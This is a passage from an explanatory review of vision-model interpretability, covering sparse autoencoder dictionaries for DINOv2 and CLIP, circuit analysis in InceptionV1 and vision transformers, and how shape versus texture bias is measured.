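On DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, the relaxed version reached an $R^2$ of 89.3%, almost the same as the TopK SAE's 89.5%, but its stability was higher, at 0.93. This is the clearest evidence that a high $R^2$ does not determine a unique dictionary, since the TopK runs reconstructed the data well with substantially different atoms. The relaxed version's higher stability may partly reflect its initialisation, because each atom in the published pseudocode starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres start from the same dictionary.

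A reproducible dictionary could still be wrong, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested SAEs on collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They trained each SAE on the pooled activations, with as many atoms as there were objects in the set, and measured how well the best single atom indicated whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and the TopK SAE 81%. The TopK result is weaker than it looks, because each collage contains only four objects and always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set.

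Matching pursuit changes the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes every entry of the code at once, which is a problem when atoms point in similar directions. Suppose two unit-length atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the activation equals the first atom. The activation's dot products with the two atoms are 1 and 0.8, so a code that kept both values would count much of the activation twice. A trained encoder can partly correct for this, but *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that such encoders struggle when concepts are strongly correlated.

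The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects one atom at a time:

1. Compare the activation with every atom and pick the best match.
2. Subtract that atom's contribution.
3. Compare what remains with the dictionary and pick again, until the code has the desired number of atoms.

With the two overlapping atoms, nothing remains after the first step, so the second atom gets a strength of zero. In the earlier example with three atoms, the ordinary encoder gains nothing from a second atom, because the other two atoms have negative products with the input. Matching pursuit instead compares the remainder, $(0, 0.1)$, with the dictionary, and the second atom matches it with strength 0.087. Adding this atom cuts the loss of squared length from 1.2% to 0.3%.

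Each step reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, so a researcher can choose the number of atoms after training. The procedure also suits hierarchies, because a general atom such as "animal" can explain part of the activation before a specific one such as "rabbit" explains the rest. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that, on artificial data with a known hierarchy, matching pursuit recovered the structure within and between levels, while other SAEs, including a Matryoshka SAE, did not. The researchers built these data around the structure that matching pursuit favours, so the result is better evidence of a weakness in the other SAEs than of how common such hierarchies are in real vision models.

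### One vector per image or one per patch

An SAE can be trained on any set of vectors, so the researcher must choose which to use. For questions about whole objects, this choice matters more than the SAE's design.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the class token receives one vector per image, so each entry of its code describes the whole image. An atom might stand for "whale" or "street at night". The code is not divided by position, so finding the part of the image that activates a feature requires another method. The code can reflect the arrangement of parts only as far as the class token encodes it. The same is true for a pooled embedding, which combines the tokens into one vector, for example by averaging them.

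Class tokens are convenient for comparing whole layers or models. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the class tokens of each layer at many points during training. They tracked features by comparing which images activated them. Features changed layers mostly early in training, and moved towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones. The researchers treat the SAE atoms only as candidate features, because an atom may be unstable, a mixture, or one fragment of a feature that the SAE split.

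Training on patch tokens provides one vector per patch, or 256 per image in the DINOv2 model described earlier, so a researcher can map where each feature is active. But the SAE encodes each token separately, and the loss averages the errors. Shuffling the tokens across images would therefore leave the total loss unchanged. *Priors in Time* (2025), a study of language models, shows that the BatchTopK objective implicitly treats the codes of different samples as independent draws from one distribution. Neighbouring patches of a photograph clearly violate this assumption.

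An SAE trained this way never receives the tokens for an eye and a mouth together as a single input. It can learn an atom for "eye above a mouth" only if attention has already encoded this relation in individual tokens, and the loss does not favour such an atom.

Some features learned from individual tokens seem to depend on context. In a dictionary for DINOv2, Fel, Lubana and colleagues found one feature active on barbers but not on their clients, and another active on the shadows of dogs. Both suggest that tokens carry information about the surrounding scene. But the researchers chose these examples because they were interesting, and a barber may also differ from a client in posture or clothing, which nearby patches would reveal.

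### Missing curve detectors in InceptionV1

In a convolutional network, the vector of channel values at one position is the counterpart of a patch token. Gorton trained SAEs on these vectors from five early layers of InceptionV1. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet image, sampled to favour large activations because most positions lie on backgrounds and produce small ones. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many atoms as the layers had neurons, and each SAE trained on 5 billion activations.

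InceptionV1 was a good test because researchers had already studied its curve detectors in detail. These neurons respond to curves of particular orientations, but researchers had found none for some orientations. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of various orientations and radii and measured how strongly each feature responded. Some of the SAE's features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to the missing orientations. The network represented these curves as combinations of neurons, so studying single neurons could not reveal them.

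The artificial curves make this result more convincing than top-activating images would, because only the curve changes from one stimulus to the next. A similar gain appeared in an earlier layer, which contained a neuron that previous researchers had been unable to categorise. The SAE split this neuron into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes.

An SAE's settings affect which features it finds. Gorton suspected that the weak double-curve feature from the previous section was an error made by the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger L1 penalty. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew. This supports the suspicion, but it also means whether a double curve counts as a feature of InceptionV1 depends partly on the penalty strength $\lambda$.

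The choice of neurons to train on also matters. Some InceptionV1 layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton at first trained on a single branch in two of these layers, assuming that each feature would belong to one branch. A later SAE trained on all the branches of one layer showed that many features spread across them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight on the branch Gorton had used. The curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so the original finding still holds, but the single-branch SAEs had missed other features.

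### Patch-level features in CLIP

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, introduced PatchSAE, an SAE for a CLIP model that divides each image into 14 × 14 patches. They trained it on ImageNet images, using the outputs of the 11th of the model's 12 layers. The dictionary has 49,152 atoms, 64 times the 768 dimensions of a token. Training uses an L1 penalty and averages the loss over the class token and all the patch tokens.

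The features range from "yellow" and "net" to "dog's nose" and "hen", and one responds to the printed word "MILK". The hen feature was active on the bird in two pictures of hens in different styles, while other features tracked what differed between the pictures. Not every feature was interpretable. Many were rarely active, responded weakly and had top images from unrelated classes. Interpretable features were more common among those that were active often and strongly.

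Lim and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these features. They replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out selected atoms. CLIP's classifications changed, which showed that the atoms contain information that distinguishes the classes. The researchers then adapted CLIP to a new task by training a few additional input tokens. Most of the improvement came from new connections between existing features and the task's classes, and relatively little from new features.

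To describe an entire image, PatchSAE counts the patches on which each feature is active. If $h_j[s]$ is the strength of feature $s$ on token $j$ and $\tau$ is a small threshold, its score for the image is

$$A[s] = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big(h_j[s] > \tau\big).$$

A feature active on 12 patches scores 12, wherever those patches are. Two images with the same token codes in different places would have identical scores, even if one showed a face and the other a jumble. Scrambling a photograph would change the codes somewhat, but the counting step discards their arrangement.

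### How many features are active at once?

PatchSAE's dictionary has many more atoms than the space it describes has dimensions, but the linear representation hypothesis also requires few atoms to be active at once. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released more than 80 SAEs for vision models and found that good reconstruction took surprisingly many active atoms. In a CLIP model with 32 × 32-pixel patches, SAEs needed roughly 500 or more per patch, while SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small use between 12 and 74 per token. TopK SAEs for CLIP that used 64 or 128 active atoms still had polysemantic features.

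The researchers offer several explanations. An image token may contain more information than a text token, and this CLIP model divides an image into only about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 at a time. The class token may need many features because it summarises the entire image. Training methods developed for language models may also be unsuitable for vision. The researchers did not test these explanations against one another.

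The number of active atoms also depends on how much error a researcher accepts. Most of the SAEs trained on CLIP's patch tokens explained 99% of the variance with 758 to 1,008 active atoms. The SAE for the second-to-last layer had a much stronger sparsity penalty and used only 89 active atoms, but it explained only 72%. The higher counts are small relative to the dictionary of 49,152 atoms, but they are hard to call sparse because a code with 1,000 active atoms is no shorter than the activation it is supposed to simplify. Each token has 768 numbers, so any 768 independent directions can reproduce it exactly, whatever those directions mean.

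Joseph and colleagues also measured how the model's classification loss changed when they replaced a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction. Their score is 100% if the loss stays the same and 0% if it is as high as when the layer's output is set to zero. The table gives the results for the last layer of the CLIP model.

| Tokens and method | Active atoms | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
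|---|---|---|---|
| Class token, L1 | 386 | 65% | 84% |
| Class token, TopK | 64 | 84% | 103% |
| Patch tokens, L1 | 829 | 99% | 100% |

The TopK SAE outperformed the L1 SAE on the class token with a sixth as many active atoms, so the high counts are at least partly due to the training method. The 100% for patch tokens is uninformative because CLIP computes its output from the class token alone, and patch tokens can't affect that output after the last layer. An SAE applied there would score 100% however badly it reconstructed them.

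A score above 100% means that the model performed better with the reconstruction than with its own activation. The improvement was small, with the loss falling from 6.762 to 6.758, whereas setting the layer to zero raised it to 6.909. But the effect grew steadily over the last layers, and a similar one appeared in the middle layers of DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, though they consider the mechanism unclear. Training the SAE on ImageNet may also contribute. CLIP was trained on a much wider range of images, so an SAE that drops directions irrelevant to ImageNet could improve classification there while losing information needed for other images.

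### Groups of classes in DINOv2

The class token seems to acquire its information about the image in the later layers. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 12,288 atoms and an L1 penalty on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed the token almost perfectly with very few active atoms, but a simple classifier could extract almost nothing from it. The token was easy to reconstruct because it hardly varied between images, and a good reconstruction score means little in that case.

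Olson and colleagues searched the later layers for features that correspond to groups of classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to a hierarchy in which, for example, a Pembroke corgi is a corgi and a corgi is a dog. For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest group in the hierarchy that contains them all. The feature's coverage is the share of that group's classes that activate it. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. One exception responded to seven bird classes, but ImageNet has 59, so its coverage was only 0.119.

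Ninety features at layer 36 responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1. They matched groups such as whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. DINOv2 learned without labels, so it must have picked up these groupings from the images.

The 90 features are less than 1% of the dictionary, and full coverage is easier to reach in a small group. Animals or objects in the same group also tend to look alike, so a feature for whales may reflect a shared appearance rather than knowledge of taxonomy. Olson and colleagues mapped the image regions that contributed to one such feature and found them mostly on the whales. This does not show whether the feature depends on the animal's shape or its skin.

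### A dictionary for every token of DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues combine several of these methods to build a 32,000-atom dictionary for a smaller DINOv2 model. They put all the tokens of each image, including the class token and the registers, into a single training set. The 1.4 million ImageNet images yield about 365 million vectors per pass. The SAE uses BatchTopK to enforce the budget of 8 active atoms per token, and an archetypal constraint with 128,000 cluster centres keeps the atoms close to real activations. After 50 passes, $R^2$ exceeded 88%.

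Including the extra tokens gave the dictionary several features that are active only on the registers and follow properties of the whole scene, such as its lighting or motion blur. Some features of patch tokens are active everywhere except on the object. The dictionary's features also overlap more than the linear representation hypothesis would predict.

An $R^2$ of 88% with so few active atoms is good evidence that much of the variation between tokens can be compressed into short codes. By contrast, Prisma's SAEs have hundreds of active atoms, although they were trained on other models and mostly to achieve smaller errors. For both kinds of SAE, however, $R^2$ measures only how much variance is lost, and a small loss may matter a great deal. Suppose a single direction distinguishes intact faces from scrambled ones and accounts for 1% of the variance. A dictionary could lose this direction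 completely and still reach an $R^2$ of 99%.

Conversely, a large reconstruction error may be harmless for a given task. In the ninth of CLIP's 12 layers, Prisma's L1 SAE explained only 76% of the class token's variance, but inserting its reconstruction preserved 99.8% of ImageNet classification performance, as measured by the loss. The unexplained variance could still matter for a task that depends on the arrangement of parts, which this loss does not test.

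Pooling all the tokens makes $R^2$ even less informative about whole images. The class token, which summarises the image, is only one of the 261 vectors from each DINOv2 image. If all the tokens varied equally, a dictionary that explained none of the class token's variance would lose less than half a percentage point of $R^2$.

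## Circuits: how features are built from other features

A list of features, whether neurons or SAE atoms, leaves out how the model computes them. Two features may both be active on dogs, but the list won't show whether one produces the other. A circuit includes this information. Olah and colleagues define it as a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weighted connections between them.

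Circuits matter for understanding how parts form a whole because a connection between features can depend on position. In a convolutional network, a researcher can sometimes see from the weights where one part has to be relative to another.

### Weights with positions

The connection between an earlier channel and a later one is a small grid of numbers. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights for each earlier channel, one for every position it covers. If $a_i(p)$ is the activation of the earlier channel $i$ at position $p$, and $w_{ij}(\delta)$ is the weight at offset $\delta$ from the filter's centre, the later channel $j$ computes

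$$a_j(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i \sum_{\delta} w_{ij}(\delta)\, a_i(p+\delta)\Big).$$

The bias $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The earlier feature excites the later one from that position if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

A made-up car detector has a bias of −1. Its grid for car windows has weights of 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, and its grid for wheels has the opposite signs. A car window at the top and a wheel at the bottom contribute 1 each, so adding the bias gives an activation of 1. With only one of these parts, the sum is 0. If the two parts swap places, the sum is −3, so the detector stays inactive even though both parts are present.

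Researchers can interpret the grids of weights only once they know what the channels respond to. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares interpreting them to reading a program with variables such as "is_wheel" and "is_car" whose definitions are missing. The weights supply the definitions, but a researcher first has to work out the variable names.

### From lines to curves

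*Curve Detectors* (2020) shows that ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 respond to curves, each with a preferred orientation. Gorton later found SAE features for orientations missing from this set. Simple drawings of curves raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. As a curve turned away from one neuron's preferred orientation, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose.

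Many of the top images for one of these neurons show clocks, so the neuron could be a clock detector. To test this, the researchers examined its connections to the previous layer. Before the ReLU, the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so multiplying each of those activations by its weight gives that earlier neuron's exact contribution. The researchers visualised these contributions and found that the neuron was responding to the curve in the image.

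Olah and colleagues explain how the network builds such a neuron from simpler curve detectors in the layer before it. The grid of weights connecting an early detector to a later one of the same orientation has positive weights along a curve and negative or near-zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore responds most when short curved pieces line up along an arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it all along that arc. The grids rotate with the neuron's preferred orientation, so anyone who understands one of these circuits largely understands the others.

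In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced how a vision model builds curve detectors from pixels. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to small edges and stripes. The model combines these into rudimentary line detectors, then combines those into better line detectors and early curve detectors. It then combines these into the final curve detectors.

The account simplifies the network. Many of these connections pass through an intermediate step with its own ReLU, which the published grids do not reflect. Olah and colleagues also do not understand the role of many small weights, although they saw no sign of a second, unrelated cause of activation.

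### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Someone who understands a circuit should be able to write it from scratch. Cammarata and colleagues took a blank network and set its weights by hand, following their account of how the circuit detects curves and without copying the trained values. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but its rotational symmetry allows a compact description. They then showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. The handmade neurons' responses approximated those of the trained ones, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

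In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) compares this procedure to how biologists explain a mechanism, by taking it apart and then building a model from the parts. Rabiza concludes that the researchers decomposed this piece of InceptionV1 correctly.

The test is demanding, since a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced neurons that responded to the wrong stimuli. But it shows only that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce the main behaviour on drawn curves. The natural neurons also behave in other ways. For example, barely visible changes to a curve can shift their activation by several standard deviations, and a handmade circuit could match the overall pattern without reproducing this sensitivity.

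The short pieces of a curve would activate the neuron much less if they were scattered, so the curve circuit is sensitive to their arrangement. It is the most thoroughly tested vision-model circuit described here, but a curve is only one part of an object's outline.

### Windows, wheels and dog heads

In a later layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a real neuron that resembles the made-up car detector. It combines features from the previous layer and responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. Based on its weights, it should respond less to a car with its wheels above its windows. But the weights specify only a rough vertical order, which a bus or a van could also match.

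The car circuit is hard to follow into the next layer, which has no dedicated car neuron. That layer represents the car feature in superposition, spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, so the weights become ambiguous. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection has 25 possible relationships to account for. This is the main reason later work builds circuits from SAE features.

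A circuit for dog heads spans four layers and detects something closer to the shape of an object. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and each inhibits the other. Some of the neurons respond to a head joined to a neck, and their weights favour a head on the correct side only. The pathways then meet in neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way. The weights still depend on position there, with excitatory regions that extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads so that the snouts meet at the same point.

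Separate pathways would be unnecessary if the network only had to detect eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The circuit is therefore good evidence that InceptionV1 uses the arrangement of a dog's head. It doesn't show how much the final neurons depend on that arrangement, because eyes, fur and snouts also influence them through more direct connections that bypass the two pathways. *Zoom In* infers the circuit from the weights and leaves testing it by editing those weights for later work.

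### Why transformers need other methods

In a vision transformer, attention computes the connections between tokens anew for each image instead of using a fixed grid of weights. Two features, such as an eye and a mouth, may therefore interact in one photograph and not in the next. A complete graph of the features on each of the hundreds of tokens would also be far too large to read.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Through Circuits* that most research on vision circuits has identified important neurons, channels or features without modelling the connections between them. The methods below do model connections, but each leaves something out to keep the graph manageable.

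### The residual replacement model

Each layer of a transformer reads from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes this stream with SAE features and uses a graph to show how the features at one layer affect those at the next. Each feature's node is its activation averaged over all tokens, and each layer also has an error node for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An edge is the estimated effect of one node on another in the next layer.

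To find the circuit behind a classification, the method works backwards:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the residual stream at every layer.
2. In the last layer, keep the $k$ nodes with the largest effect on the score of the target class.
3. In the layer before, estimate the edge from every node $u$ to every node $d$ already in the circuit:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u').$$

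4. Keep the $k$ nodes whose edges have the largest sum, and repeat until the first layer.

Here $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the data set. Suppose $u$ is 3 above its median, raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 0.5, and raising $d$ by 1 raises $m$ by 2. The edge's value is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The formula assumes that these effects stay proportional over the range from $u'$ to $u$, which is only approximately true. Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy, so the researchers correct them by removing and rescaling some of the paths they flow through.

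A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour of the full model. If $C$ is the circuit, $G$ the full graph and $\varnothing$ an empty circuit, the score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the class score is 10 with the full graph, 2 with the empty circuit and 9 with the chosen circuit, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%. The researchers tested 1,500 ImageNet images on DINOv2, CLIP and a transformer trained with labels (ViT).

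| Nodes in the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features chosen by edges, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features chosen by edges, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons chosen by edges, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The comparison with neurons is strong evidence that SAE features are better building blocks for compact circuits. But each figure is the area under a curve of performance across many circuit sizes, so the 94.1% is not the faithfulness of the small circuits the researchers draw and interpret, which have only three nodes per layer.

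They also measured what happens when they remove a circuit from the model. Their circuits scored above 99%, but circuits of random features scored between 78% and 90%, so the test is easy to pass. In a more informative test of the connections inside a circuit, they ablated its nodes at one layer and measured how far the activations of its later nodes fell. The average fall was about 54%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The selected features influence one another, but much of what drives the later features lies outside the circuit.

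The method can also explain a single feature if $m$ is that feature's activation instead of a class score. For a feature active on upper-half curves in the ViT, it gives a sequence much like the one in InceptionV1. Colour-contrast features feed into a line detector, which feeds into a curve detector, and the line and curve detectors together produce the final feature. The similarity is notable because the architectures are so different, although the transformer's circuit has not passed a test as strict as rebuilding it by hand.

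The position circuit is more directly about layout. Some features in the early layers are active only at particular rows, columns or patches of the image. In the circuit, several of these combine into features for broader regions, which then contribute to a feature active on the left side of objects. The researchers infer that position features help the model represent how an object is laid out. That is plausible, since the left side of an object is not a fixed place in the image. But an error node also contributes to the left-side feature, so part of the explanation is missing. The circuit also doesn't show how the model determines where the object begins and ends.

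Averaging over tokens makes both circuits readable but, like PatchSAE's counting step, discards where each feature is active. The edges do include the effects of attention, because the gradients reflect them, but they don't show which tokens exchanged information or why. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not explicitly explain what the attention layers or the MLP blocks do. (An MLP block is the small network that processes each token separately after attention.)

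### Circuits of heads and blocks

Żukowska and colleagues build circuits from the model's own components, without an SAE. Each attention head and MLP block is a node. An edge is one component's contribution, through the residual stream, to the input of a later one. Their method, Vi-CD, looks for the smallest set of edges that lets the model recognise a given class.

For each class they used 128 images that the model classifies correctly. They made a second version of each image by cutting out the object and filling the gap with plausible background. Vi-CD then takes the edges one at a time. It replaces what an edge carries for the original image with what it carries for the version without the object. If the class score hardly changes, Vi-CD discards the edge for good. For a component $v$ that receives contributions $r_u$ from earlier components $u$, the input is

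$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \big),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\tilde x$ is the version without the object, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not.

Faithfulness here means the accuracy that remains when only the circuit's edges carry information about the object. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best competing method, which the researchers adapted from language models, needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy.

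These accuracies are for images of the target class, so a circuit that favoured the class on every image would also do well. The researchers also merged the circuits for two classes, and the combined circuit could tell the classes apart without further training, which partly answers this concern.

A class may have more than one faithful circuit. Circuits found for the same class using different samples of images had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, so 60 to 80% of the edges that appeared in at least one of two circuits appeared in both. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. If so, an edge missing from one circuit may still play a part in the model.

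The circuits are nonetheless specific enough to allow targeted changes in behaviour. CLIP can mistake an apple for an iPod because of a paper label, and Vi-CD can find the edges through which such text influences the model. Żukowska and colleagues estimated how the text shifts the activations along these edges and removed that shift. With large printed words, the share of images on which the text misled CLIP fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

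Vi-CD finds the route that information takes through the model but doesn't describe the information itself. Each attention head is a single node, however many tokens it connects, but all the heads in a layer share one receiving node, so an edge into that node doesn't identify which head uses the information. Vi-CD also leaves the attention patterns unexplained, and they can change during the test because changing a head's input can change where it attends.

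Removing the whole object removes its colour, texture, parts and outline together, so a circuit that responds to the difference may depend on any of these. The circuit for corgis shares more edges with the circuit for another corgi breed than with the one for revolvers, but this would also be true if the model recognised corgis by their fur.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input instead of reproducing a single activation. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for CLIP, in which the features of one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $z_i$ is the sparse code at layer $i$ and $W^{i\to j}$ is the set of directions it uses at layer $j$, the prediction is

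$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i W^{i \to j}.$$

The nodes are the features in the codes. Each term of the sum is an edge, which shows how much the features of layer $i$ contribute to the output at layer $j$. Chatzoudis and colleagues add up the contributions of all the features in a layer, so their published results describe connections between layers, not between individual features.

They tested the transcoders by replacing the model's MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for a CLIP model with 32 × 32 pixel patches. The unmodified model scores 80.42%.

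| MLP blocks replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 of 12 | 80.72% | 80.58% |
| Last 5 | 80.72% | 80.44% |
| Last 9 | 80.78% | 75.36% |
| All 12 | 80.86% | 68.90% |

The stable results for the class token are weak evidence of how the model recognises an object, because the patch tokens still pass through the original MLP blocks and the class token can collect the finished information from them through attention. The transcoders' errors do more damage when the transcoders also process the patches in the early layers, where the model begins to build features from the image. Small errors there accumulate because each layer receives the imperfect output of the one before. With smaller patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the loss was milder, from 84.34% to 80.94%.

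Chatzoudis and colleagues also ranked the layers by their contribution to the last MLP output. For patch tokens, most of the contribution came from the last layer, while for the class token it came from many layers. When they replaced this output for all tokens and left out the highest-ranked layer for each image, accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell from 80.54% to 74.94%. When they kept only the top four layers, accuracy was 80.56%. The ranking shows which layers matter for the classification, but not what those layers contribute.

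The method does not decompose the original attention layers, which stay in the model and continue to move information between tokens. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave this to future work.

### From parts to a whole object

Faithfulness scores from these methods are not comparable, because one measures the recovered class score over many circuit sizes and the others measure accuracy under different replacements. None of them measures whether a circuit preserves the model's use of shape. If the model recognises an object by its texture, a circuit that does the same could reproduce the class score perfectly.

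The class circuits that researchers have interpreted in transformers look more like lists of parts and properties. In the ViT, the residual replacement model traced the class "freight car" to features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Graffiti is a shortcut, since it often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. Removing such shortcut features in seven classes made the model better at distinguishing real examples from images with only the shortcut. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The circuits had clearly identified features that the model uses, but the freight car circuit doesn't specify where the wheels are in relation to the container.

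The circuit for Granny Smith apples, from the same model, does include shape. Features for green dominate the first layers, a feature for round shapes appears in layer 6, and a feature for this kind of apple combines the two in layer 9. Roundness is a property of the whole outline, so this circuit comes closest of these transformer circuits to explaining how a model recognizes a global shape, though round is about the simplest shape. The circuit comes from a single image, and the researchers did not test whether the feature needs a complete round outline or would respond to a few curved edges.

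InceptionV1's car and dog-head circuits explain more, because their weights specify how parts must be positioned relative to one another. But the car circuit covers only two kinds of part, and the dog-head circuit covers only a head and its neck. None of the circuits described here explains how a model recognises a whole object, such as a dog, from the arrangement of its parts.

Omitting attention is a serious obstacle to finding such a circuit in transformers. An MLP block processes each token separately, so it cannot relate an eye in one patch to a mouth in another until attention has combined information from the two patches. A circuit that treats attention as a black box may show the eye, the mouth and the face, but it will miss the step that relates their positions. The next section describes experiments that restrict attention to nearby patches to test how much shape recognition depends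 on that step.

Vi-CD could also be adapted to the problem by changing the comparison image. A researcher could use an image with the same pieces in a different order, as in the pairs Doshi and colleagues designed, instead of an image without the object. Since both images would contain the same parts, the surviving edges would be those that carry the difference in arrangement.

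## How holistic shape is measured in vision models

Researchers may have failed to find a circuit for whole objects because their methods miss it or because the models don't have one. A network that recognises dogs by their fur does no computation on the whole dog, so a decomposition has none to find. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a model uses global shape before they conclude that its features miss it.

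### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture belong to different classes. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to a lemur and a black swan. On such images, people choose the shape's class about 95% of the time, while standard networks like ResNet-50 choose the texture's class in 70 to 80% of cases, according to Doshi and colleagues.

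The architecture does not force this preference. When Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues trained the same network on a stylized version of ImageNet, it learned to rely on shape instead. The usual way to score such changes is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of images for which the model names the class of the shape and $n_t$ the number for which it names the class of the texture.

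Shape bias is the share of a model's shape and texture answers that name the shape. A model that names the shape in 20 of 100 images and the texture in 60 has a shape bias of 25%. If further training weakens its response to texture so that it names the texture in only 20 images, its shape bias rises to 50%, although it still names the shape in only 20. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% correct for shape and 2% for texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

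Measured shape bias also depends on which labels the networks can choose from. With all of ImageNet's labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the standard cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. With the benchmark's restricted list of labels, the same networks named the shape in 20% of the same images and the texture in 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list.

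Cue-conflict images also may not test global shape. Kim and colleagues compared how well models recognise different classes from the shapes in these images, from edge drawings and from silhouettes. Across classes, performance on the cue-conflict shapes correlated with performance on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. A model could therefore have a high shape bias because it responds to short stretches of contour.

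Doshi and colleagues found another problem, which is that style transfer also fills the background with the conflicting texture. When they confined the texture to the object, shape bias rose consistently across 86 models. The gain was about as large as the one from training on stylized images, even though the models had not changed.

### Removing one cue at a time

A model may follow texture when shape and texture conflict and still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that shape information can survive in the middle layers even when it doesn't decide the output. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues measured what ordinary recognition depends on by removing one cue at a time and recording how much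 of its original accuracy each model kept.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares, and to disrupt local shape they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, 83% without global shape and only 28% without local shape. Without local shape, people kept 76% of their accuracy and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

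The conclusion about texture is less certain because the manipulations differ in strength. The researchers found that a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. They also chose most of the test photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, which may make that architecture look more robust than it is.

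ResNet-50 still recognised most of the animals and objects when the squares of the 3 × 3 grid were shuffled, which disrupts global shape. Each square is about 75 pixels wide, large enough to contain a cat's face. The model can therefore do without the overall arrangement, but shuffling doesn't test whether it could use the arrangement if it had to.

### Small windows and flipped silhouettes

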